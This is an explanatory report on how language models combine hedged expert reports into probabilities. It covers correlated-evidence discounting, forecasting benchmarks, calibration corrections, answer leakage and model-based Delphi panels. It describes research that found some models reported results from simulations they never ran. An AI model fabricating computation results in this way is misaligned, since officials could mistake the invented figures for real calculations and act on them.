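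A second report can be useful even if it shares evidence with the first. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man who doubts a newspaper story buys another copy of the same paper to check it. The second copy adds nothing, but a different newspaper that relied on the same wire report would add a little, though less than one with its own reporter. Similarly, Report C adds a little if its author checked Report A's reasoning before repeating its conclusion.

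For n equally reliable reports whose errors all have the same correlation ρ, the number of independent reports they are worth is

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)).

With ρ = 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than 2. Reading one source repeatedly can reduce reading errors but can't correct the source's own mistakes. Bara shows that the formula is exact for errors that follow a normal distribution, so it is only an approximation for expert reports.

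Listing each report's sources helps identify shared evidence, but reports with different sources aren't necessarily independent. Two datasets may sample the same population, or two authors may have spoken to people who heard the same rumour. Authors can also hide a common source if they want to seem independent. When a model paraphrases a report, it may add something it learned in training, so an apparent copy can contain information that wasn't in the original.

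### Telling a model to count each source once

A language model may correctly identify reports that share evidence and still give that evidence too much weight when combining them. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 groups of medical publications in which two came from the same trial. Across three groups, the model picked out the independent publication all 30 times it was asked directly, but it gave too much credit to the second publication from the same trial all 15 times it was asked to weigh the evidence. In later groups, telling the model to organise the evidence by study cut the error rate from 4 in 5 attempts to none. The samples were small, so these results are only suggestive.

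The obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests this on problems with exact answers. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact with a base rate of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each issue three reports on it, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The dependence between reports from the same source varies across cases from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical reports). The prompt states all these numbers, so the correct probability follows from Bayes' rule.

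Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports at a dependence of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and only one when they are copies. The correct discount is therefore often between counting every report and counting each source once.

Four models each answered 2,976 cases. With no special instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 was within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to sources whose reports agreed, and treated three identical reports almost as if they were independent. GPT-6 Luna relied too little on the reports and often just repeated the base rate. Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning modes off, which may explain some of the difference.

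The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. The table gives the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one. This is also how much worse the model's Brier score should be than that of a forecaster who always gives the correct probability.

| Model and prompt | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
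| Opus 5.5, no instruction | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Opus 5.5, count once | 0.044 | 0.023 | 0.012 | about 0 |
| Haiku 5.5, no instruction | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Haiku 5.5, count once | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

Opus followed the instruction perfectly, so it discarded four of the six reports when all six were independent, and its answer went from almost exact to much worse. Sol had almost the same loss. Haiku tended to double count, and the instruction corrected this, which helped when the reports were closely related but hurt when they were nearly independent.

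At a dependence of 0, where the instruction discards the most information, Luna's error fell from 0.079 to 0.065. Yet Luna gave the answer the rule required in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the required answer was the base rate. The instruction seems to have made Luna repeat the base rate less often. An agency that checked only whether a model followed the instruction would have rated Opus and Sol highest and Luna lowest, although Luna benefited most and Opus and Sol least.

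Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note. They told the models that copies add nothing and that related reports may add something, and asked them to avoid both over- and under-counting. The note hardly worsened any of the four models' estimates, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did when the reports were copies. A ministry that doesn't know how its model handles shared evidence would probably be safer with the note than with a strict rule.

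Real reports don't come with a stated accuracy or degree of dependence. When the researchers withheld some of the numbers and described the dependence in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 when every number was stated. The models no longer had enough information to find the exact answer, so the drop wasn't necessarily a reasoning failure. Still, near-perfect scores with every number stated are weak evidence of how well a model would combine Reports A and B.

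### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

In October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal tested whether models update their probabilities correctly as evidence arrives (*From Prompts to Posteriors*). In their main test, a model had to identify a protein from a series of experiments. The prompt gave the starting probability of each of eight protein classes and the probability of each experimental result for each class. The researchers invented the proteins, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

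When five open-weight models answered without reasoning first, their probabilities were far from correct after only a few experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but assigned it too much or too little probability. With reasoning on, the three models that supported it came very close to the correct probabilities. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes, and they often checked a correct answer over and over.

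A harder version had no simple formula for the answer. Without access to code, the models correctly identified the need for a simulation, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced good approximations once it could write and run Python. Models can therefore often set up the right calculation but need software to carry it out. An invented simulation result is worse than a small arithmetic error because an official could mistake it for a real calculation.

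Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models gave consistent probabilities for related future events. One rule was that the chances of all possible outcomes should add up to 100%. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, answers were inconsistent in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked about the events in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

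Reading each report in a separate conversation keeps one report from influencing the reading of another, but the chances of an on-time election, a postponement and a cancellation may then not add up to 100%. A reasonable compromise is for the ministry to have the model read the reports separately and then use code to check the total.

### What is lost when experts pass on only probabilities

Combining probabilities can't recover facts that the probabilities leave out. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two equally common connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one the company delivered. Each agent correctly gives a 50% chance that the two match, and no formula can get anything but 50% from those numbers. If the agents share the connector types instead, they know whether the two match.

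Chu and Shen tested a more complicated version with 60 pairs of orders and products. When three models passed on only their probabilities, the combined forecasts were right in 44 of the 60 cases. When a fixed program passed the product details to a model, that model was right every time. The two larger models had calculated their own probabilities correctly, so passing on probabilities instead of the facts reduced the accuracy.

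Probabilities can be enough when the evidence is independent. In another test, three agents each had a reading from a sensor that was right 70% of the time, and all saw the same inspection result. For both larger models, the correct Bayesian formula, which counts the shared inspection only once, gave the exact answer in every case.

The election could resemble either test. Suppose Report A mentions, as background, that a single firm prints all the country's ballot papers. Report B mentions that the same firm has gone bankrupt, but its author doesn't know that the firm prints ballots. Neither fact worries the author who reports it, but together they make a postponement much more likely. A formula that receives only the probabilities 0.70 and 0.60 can't account for this, but a language model that reads both reports might.

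Giving a model all the facts doesn't guarantee it will use them. In a third test, Chu and Shen gave one model a table with 1,024 entries in a compact code and asked it to look one up. It got 22 of 25 answers right with a limited reasoning budget and all 25 with a larger one. Long reports could cause similar failures, so the model should quote the facts behind any change it makes to the pooled figure.

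### Code for the arithmetic, a model for the reasons

Early experiments favoured averaging a model's forecast with the human forecast over asking the model to revise its own. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 real events, then showed them the median human forecast and let them revise their answers. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did better, at 0.13 and 0.14. The gaps were small, though statistically significant, and both models are now very old. Newer forecasting systems that have a model reconcile several forecasts may do better.

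Code should do the arithmetic once the pipeline has the probabilities and an estimate of how much evidence the reports share. Opus 5.5 might get the same answer, but it could also make an error, and the calculation takes only one line of code. A program also gives the same result every time, and the ministry can see how that result changes with each assumption.

The model is more useful for questions that require reading the reports. It can check whether "a senior official" in one report and "a source at the electoral commission" in another could be the same person. It can also look for facts that matter only in combination, such as the two about the printing firm. If what it finds leads it to a different probability than the formula gives, the pipeline should show both figures and the facts behind the difference.

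With dozens of reports, the ministry may need a map of the sources and assumptions they share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses this problem for research papers and suggests Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that link judgements to their evidence and assign probabilities to the links. It warns that the papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two are correlated, so comparing reports in pairs may not be enough.

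For Reports A and B, a simple formula covers everything from separate to identical evidence:

combined log-odds = base rate + w × [(A − base rate) + (B − base rate)].

Using the discount for correlated reports, w is 1 / (1 + ρ). Separate evidence means w = 1, which is Bayesian combination, and identical evidence means w = 0.5, which is the average of the log-odds. The results are as follows:

| Evidence behind Reports A and B | Base rate 0.50 | Base rate 0.80 |
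|---|---|---|
| Separate (ρ = 0) | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| The same (ρ = 1) | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Report B rests on one official's account, and Report A doesn't name its sources. If Report A's author relied entirely on the same official, the combined chance is 0.65 whichever base rate is right, because each author has already taken the base rate into account. If the two authors have separate evidence, the combined chance is 0.78 or 0.47 depending on the base rate they started from, so the ministry also needs to know that rate.

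## Whether the resulting probabilities are calibrated

The formulas for combining the three invented reports put the chance of an on-time election anywhere from 0.36 to 0.90. One election can't show which formula was right, but many similar ones could. Suppose that elections with reports like these take place on time 70% of the time. A forecaster who always answers p then has an expected Brier score of

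0.7 × 0.3 + (p − 0.7)² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

The 0.21 is unavoidable for anyone who can't tell which of these elections will be late. The rest comes from poor calibration and grows with the square of the error.

| Answer | Where it came from | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | Bayesian, all three reports, base rate 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.47 | Bayesian, Reports A and B, base rate 0.80 | 0.26 |
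| 0.50 | No information | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | Average of all three reports | 0.21 |
| 0.78 | Bayesian, Reports A and B, base rate 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | Bayesian, all three reports, base rate 0.50 | 0.25 |

As in the earlier example, 0.90 scores no better than 0.50, so counting Report A's evidence twice could cancel out all the ministry gained from reading the reports. The average, 0.67, scores only 0.001 worse than the ideal answer. A disagreement of a few percentage points about what "likely" means therefore hardly affects the score, but it can matter near a threshold such as the ministry's 65%.

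Most of the evidence on how well models' probabilities match outcomes comes from forecasting research, where models usually have access to news, market prices or both.

### Forecasting by language models since 2023

Early results were poor. In a 2023 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park found that GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question. Danny Halawi and colleagues did better in 2024 by retrieving news articles for the model to read. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Halawi's team collected more than 5,000 questions from five platforms, and that GPT-4 with the news came close to the human crowd's Brier score.

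Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which are automated systems built around one or more models. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In four tournaments from late 2024 to mid-2025, the bots trailed by between 8.9 and 20 points per question, with no clear improvement over time. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.935).

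These results don't prove that the two teams are equally good. The spring contest had 99 shared questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The professionals won on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

These results are also only for the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, they trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. In the spring tournament, Metaculus entered dozens of its own bots, which used various models with the same simple prompt, and only one finished in the top 20 out of 173. A ministry that just asks a chatbot for a probability is unlikely to match the winners' accuracy.

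The Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, shows a similar contrast. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, both overall and among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, specialised bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer Cup. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. AI systems took the top two places when the summer Cup ended in September, and AFP reported that no AI had won the Cup before.

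ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. The institute warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

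### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system gives a question to ten copies of a language model, which work separately. Each copy searches the news, reads the results, decides what to look up next, and then writes out its reasoning and a probability. For the election, one copy might find an article about the missed funding deadline that the others never see.

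A supervising model reads the reasoning from all ten copies and lists the points on which they disagree. It then runs its own searches to settle them, for example by looking up a base rate or checking a factual claim. It gives a revised probability and rates its confidence that the revision is in the right direction. The revised figure replaces the plain average of the ten forecasts only if that rating is high. Finally, a formula moves the result away from 50%.

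The table shows Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| General public, median | 0.1451 |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.1221 |
| One copy, with search | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor that can't search | 0.1168 |
| Plain average of ten copies | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that can search | 0.1125 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.1110 |
| Complete system | 0.1076 |

Search improved the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140. Letting the model choose each search after seeing the previous results also helped, since three queries written in advance gave 0.1174 with the same search provider.

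The supervisor's contribution is less clear. It improved the uncorrected forecast from 0.1140 to 0.1125, but Alur and colleagues report that the complete system and the plain average with only the final correction both scored 0.1076. The correction alone may therefore account for all of the system's lead over the superforecasters, which was too small to be statistically significant. The correction can also improve the superforecasters' median, but the system stayed ahead even when the researchers chose the correction that improved the superforecasters' score most.

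The supervisor did worse than the plain average when it couldn't search, because it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. In the 2024 test, averaging also worked better than asking a model to revise its forecast.

The system did worse on a second set of 322 questions about politics, economics and technology, taken from an active prediction market. It forecast each question at five dates and scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106. A weighted average of the two, with about one-third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that wasn't in the price.

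### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, keeps a written summary of the evidence beside its current probability. The summary lists the main evidence on each side, a confidence level and the questions still open. After each search or other action, the model updates the summary and the probability together, then chooses its next action, for up to ten steps. The model estimates each new probability directly from the evidence so far rather than calculating it with Bayes' rule, despite the system's name.

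One test question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model started at 50% and dropped to 5% after finding that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding President Trump's executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches didn't change its estimate. It then found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which can take years to update, and submitted 28%. The other four runs missed this detail. The name did not appear on WorldAtlas in time.

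Because runs can differ this much, the system forecasts each question five times and averages the log-odds. It then corrects the average with a formula that includes a separate adjustment for each source of questions. Forecasting 400 questions this way cost about $230, or just under 60 cents a question.

Murphy measures accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. The complete system scored 73.8 on 400 ForecastBench questions, compared with 70.8 for Cassi's system. A baseline that used only the market price or a base rate for each question, with no language model, scored 69.9.

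To measure what each part contributes, Murphy started with a version that had no market prices, base rates or final correction. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the Brier Index. Market questions are the most similar to the ministry's questions because they often need judgement about a single event.

| Change | All questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | −4.6 | −8.4 |
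| All searches at once | −3.8 | +1.7 (not significant) |
| No written summary | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| One run instead of five | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Market price supplied | +3.7 | +7.1 |
| Correction by question source | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |

Searching step by step helped only on questions about data series, such as economic statistics. The written summary helped on both kinds of question, which is mildly encouraging for a pipeline that keeps evidence in labelled records. But Murphy's model kept rewriting its summary as it found new evidence, while a ministry's records of three finished reports would stay the same.

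The final correction added only 0.4 points to the complete system, which wasn't statistically significant. The ICML conference abstract for *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* is more positive. It reports that in tests on five underlying models, the summary, the repeated runs and the correction all contributed, but how much each mattered depended on the model and on whether it was given a market price.

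### Correcting the numbers

Both systems use Platt scaling, a method for adjusting probabilities that are consistently too bold or too cautious. It is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the corrected probability = a × log-odds of the original + b.

If a is greater than 1, the correction moves the probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and if a is less than 1, it moves them towards 50%. The number b shifts all of them in one direction, which would help if a system regularly underestimated the chance of an on-time election.

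Alur and colleagues found that models tend to be too cautious, for example by giving 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%. Instructions in the prompt did little to change this. They therefore set b to 0 and a to √3, or about 1.73, a value they took from earlier research to avoid tuning it to the benchmark. For the ministry's average of 0.67, the corrected log-odds would be

1.73 × 0.71 = 1.23,

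which is a probability of 0.77.

Whether the change from 0.67 to 0.77 is an improvement depends on how often such elections take place on time. If the true figure is above 72%, halfway between the two answers, the correction lowers the expected Brier score. At 70%, it raises the score slightly, from 0.211 to 0.215. (Other scores punish overconfidence more. On Metaculus's logarithmic baseline score, which Murphy also uses, answering 50% gives 0 and higher is better. Answering 0.90 when the true chance is 70% averages about −10, which is worse than having no information.)

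The best values of a and b come from a system's own record on similar questions. When Alur and colleagues learned the correction from an older set of questions, it improved the average forecast's score from 0.1140 to 0.1104. Learning it from the other questions in the same benchmark gave 0.1071, about twice the improvement.

Murphy's adjustment for each question source partly addresses this problem. It adds another number to the formula that can be positive for one source and negative for another. A single correction for all sources can damage forecasts that were already good, such as those near 0% for events that almost never happen. For a simple prompt with market prices and base rates but no search, the per-source correction raised the Brier Index by 2.7 points, while the single correction had no significant effect.

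A ministry shouldn't copy Bridgewater's value of √3 for *a*, because faithful readings of overconfident reports would need a value below 1. To find the right value, the ministry needs a collection of old reports and their outcomes, which many agencies may not have.

### Leaked answers

Most scores for the two systems come from backtests, where researchers ask about events that have already happened and try to keep the answers from the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through the model's training data from leaks through the material it receives.

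In one of Murphy's smaller tests, information from after the forecast date leaked in through a model's training data. The question, set in May 2025, was whether Ukraine would announce a presidential election before July. The Kimi model gave the correct outcome, no election, a probability of over 96%, but its reasoning mentioned an extension of martial law and the number of deputies who approved it, which weren't yet available. For the main tests, Murphy used only models whose training data ended before the forecast dates.

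Leaks through search are harder to prevent because web pages can change after the publication date they display. Alur and colleagues give the example of asking whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A search for analysis of the share price could return an article that reports the answer, even if the researchers limit the search to earlier dates.

They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained such information. When they set the forecast to 50% for every question with at least five suspicious results, the Brier score only worsened from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Murphy filtered search results by date and then had a second model check the remaining results for leaks. A later check with a different model found leaks in 21 of the 1,375 results that reached the forecaster, or 1.5%. The share of questions affected could be higher, since one question can involve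 many results, but leaks don't seem to explain most of the systems' accuracy.

Forecasts of events that haven't happened yet avoid the problem. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open prediction markets without letting it see the prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002, compared with 0.1111 for the market price (lower is better). Sixty-four questions are too few to show that the system was better than the market. Without search it scored 0.3609, much worse than always answering 50%.

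### Forecasts copied from markets

A model can also score well by repeating someone else's forecast. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and supplies the price or crowd estimate from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

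That comparison is a little harsh, because it uses the price on the day the forecast was due, which was more accurate than the older price forecasters saw. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries also scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the older price would have.

ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have given 70.9. The models therefore relied heavily on the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts less accurate on average.

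Better systems can improve on the market price. Murphy's system scored 77.1 on market questions without the price, below the 81.5 for copying it. With the price, base rates and the final correction, it scored 85.2, significantly better than the price alone. This was a backtest, so it doesn't contradict Dominus's results for the entries on the leaderboard.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also warns that a model that relies on market trackers to forecast the US Federal Reserve's decisions "will move when the market moves", even if the market is overreacting to the news. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the argument, but the problem is real for a ministry. If the model has copied a market price, the official may mistake its forecast for independent confirmation of the market.

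### Differences between topics

Average scores hide large differences between questions. In Murphy's tests, every method did about as well as guessing on whether share prices would rise. All of them did well on questions about armed conflict, mainly because some of those questions concerned events that almost never happen, such as a tenfold increase in violence. For temperatures, Murphy's system uses a simple statistical estimate instead of the language model, because the estimate works better.

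Metaculus also found differences by question type. In spring 2026, the bots trailed the professionals by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions but led by 3.47 on numerical ones. With only 63 yes-or-no questions and 21 numerical ones, these gaps could easily be due to chance.

Calibration can differ between topics. Murphy's system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on temperatures. If such errors cancel out, a system can appear well calibrated overall but still give probabilities that are consistently wrong for the one topic an agency cares about.

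Brier scores also depend on the mix of questions. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. A forecaster can get very low scores on these questions because the outcome is nearly certain. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 70% for the election has an expected score of 0.21, about twice the AIA Forecaster's average on ForecastBench. An official who sees that average in a sales presentation shouldn't expect the same score on elections that could go either way.

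### Forecasting well while ignoring the experts

A pipeline could do well on all of these tests and still misrepresent the experts, because the score depends only on the probability and the outcome. Suppose 100 experts each write a report meant to convey a 90% chance that an election will take place on time, and 70 of the elections do. A model that interprets every report correctly answers 0.90 each time and has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that ignores the reports and always answers 0.70 gets a better score, 0.21, but its answers contain no information about what the experts believe.

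The first model's poor score comes entirely from the experts' overconfidence. If the ministry chose between the two models by Brier score, it would pick the one that didn't use the reports.

Forecasting skill is some evidence that a model can understand what it reads, since the best systems depend on news articles. However, several things that improve forecasts make a model's reading of a report less faithful. Search adds evidence that the reports' authors may never have seen. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible for a forecast, but it could lead a model to read Report B's "realistic possibility" of postponement as a smaller chance than its author meant.

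Statistical correction can have the same effect. With a = 1.73, Report A's 0.70 becomes 0.81, which is just above the American range for "likely". The correction might improve the forecast, but 0.81 no longer reasonably represents what the author wrote. The pipeline should apply the correction only to the final forecast.

None of the Metaculus tournaments, ForecastBench or the main tests of the two systems scores probabilities that a model produced from expert reports alone. Some smaller experiments come closer. In one, the AIA supervisor, without search, had to turn ten written forecasts into one probability, and it did worse than the simple average of those forecasts. But the forecasts came from copies of a model, and each already included a number.

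Murphy briefly tried something closer to reading hedged reports. A final model received the written reasoning from five runs, but not their probabilities, and made its own forecast after searching for more information if needed. Its forecasts were worse than the average of the five probabilities, though Murphy gives no figures.

The earnings-call experiment by Wu, Yang and colleagues checked estimates based only on text against later outcomes, but it didn't test calibration. It also used executives' statements about their company rather than analysts' hedged judgements about an event.

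The results from the two forecasting systems are limited, but they are another reason to ask the experts who wrote Reports A and B for their own probabilities.

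## Estimating risks that have no observable outcome

A forecast about the election can be scored once the date has passed, but many of the probabilities officials want can never be scored. Suppose that in another invented passage, Report A's author writes that a criminal group attacking the electoral commission's voter register would be "unlikely" to succeed. The ministry wants a probability for that too, but there may never be an attack. If there is one and it fails, its chance of success could still have been 30% or 60%. Someone who found those two figures equally plausible beforehand should now give the lower one a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 64%, up only modestly from 50%. Records of many attacks would help more, but attackers and defences differ each time, and the commission will presumably fix whatever weakness the first group tried to use.

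Risk estimates are harder to check against outcomes when the event is rare. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. Although the second figure is five times the first, twenty years without such an epidemic would be unsurprising under either (94% likely at 0.3% a year and 74% at 1.5%).

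Conditional estimates can also lack an observable outcome. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if a certain AI capability became widely available. We can observe whether such an attack happens in 2026, but if the capability never spreads, we can't check whether tripling the estimate was right.

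*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes quantities like these as rates that hold only under stated assumptions. If the attacker has more skill or the defender has a bigger budget, the rate is a different quantity and needs a new estimate.

### The Delphi method

Such numbers usually come from structured surveys of experts. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons, without consulting the others. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree and why some gave unusually high or low figures. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much. Anonymity should keep experts from accepting a weak argument because someone famous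 made it.

Some versions don't aim for agreement. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), the experts discuss their first estimates to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. They then estimate again, and a formula combines the results. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range.

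The experts supply the numbers themselves, so a ministry with hedged reports would not have to translate "unlikely" into a probability. But the method can take a lot of time and many experts. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts and several years. Researchers still run large studies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the method with 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

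### A panel made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz use a language model in place of both the human panellists and the mediator. Five copies of the model are each given a role, such as malware analyst, former intelligence officer or compliance officer. Each reads the briefing and returns an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy acts as the mediator and writes an anonymous summary without recommending a value. The panellists then revise their estimates, and a program takes the mean or median. Repeating a ransomware study that had used human panellists cost about $11 and took 11 minutes with GPT-5.1.

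The true values of the quantities of interest are unknown, so the researchers tested the panels on substitutes with known values. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity tests, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores and short descriptions of the agents and tasks. The last column shows the error from using the average score of the remaining agents as the estimate.

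| Test | Correlation, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error of the two panels (points) | Error of the simple average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well.

These are good results, but they overstate the evidence for the method. On BountyBench, most agents are far better at repairing software flaws than at finding them, so answering with the average for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71. The estimates also came from a single round, with no mediator and no revision, so they show that the average of five role-playing copies can be accurate but don't test the Delphi procedure.

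The panel was also shown 19 correct answers of the same kind for Cybench and 22 for CyberGym, while a ministry asking about its voter register has none. On CyberGym, the estimates were furthest off when the hidden agent had beaten every agent the panel could see. This is worrying because risk estimates often concern attackers with better tools than anyone has used before.

The panellists' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. An official who read them as "almost certainly between these two numbers" would often be wrong.

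### Evidence or prior knowledge

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test without the names and descriptions of the agents and tests. The correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. They take the higher correlations with this information included as confirmation that the panels use the evidence they receive.

The collapse shows less than that. Once the identities are gone, almost nothing in the prompt distinguishes the missing agent from the others, so no method could do well. A negative correlation is even what a sensible guesser should produce. Suppose a panel always answers with the average of the visible scores. Hiding a high score lowers that average, so the panel's guesses are lowest when the true answers are highest. (A panel that did only this would have a correlation of exactly −1.)

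The test does establish that the panels need to be told which agent they are judging. Describing the benchmark without naming the agents hardly changed the correlation, and most of the improvement came from identifying them. The panels could be using the description in the briefing, or what the model learned in training about products such as Claude and GPT-4o. One panellist called GPT-4o "clearly stronger than o3-mini", a judgement that could have come from training alone.

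Memorised scores are unlikely to explain the panels' accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without supporting material, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, about three to four times their errors as panellists. The panels' errors were only slightly larger than usual for agents whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. But a model can have learned that one product is generally better than another without having memorised either score. The descriptions weren't neutral either. The one for Claude 4 Opus hints at the answer by mentioning a "higher success rate".

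A more telling experiment would swap the descriptions of two agents but keep their names unchanged. The estimates would follow the descriptions if the panel was using the briefing, or the names if it was relying on prior associations with them. Lorenz and Fritz don't report such a test.

A model should use background knowledge when estimating a risk, though using it when reading a report would be prior import. But that knowledge may not exist for the case at hand. No training data describes how well this commission protects its servers, so unless the briefing is very good, the ministry's question is closer to the version with hidden names.

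### Simulated experts beside real ones

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with three groups of human experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with help from a language model. The experts knew the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve, and that the chance without a model was 25%. In this small pilot, seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misread what they were estimating.

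The humans worked in two groups, whose estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first group by 5.0 points, so it must have differed from the second by at least 11.6. Opus 4.1's panel differed from the first group by 12.8 points. All the panels gave higher estimates for more capable models, so the evidence that risk rises with capability is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate.

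The ransomware comparison used data from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025). In that study, nine human experts and five experts simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how AI would change ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert estimated the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group would attempt per year, the chance of success at several steps and the damage, at five levels of AI capability.

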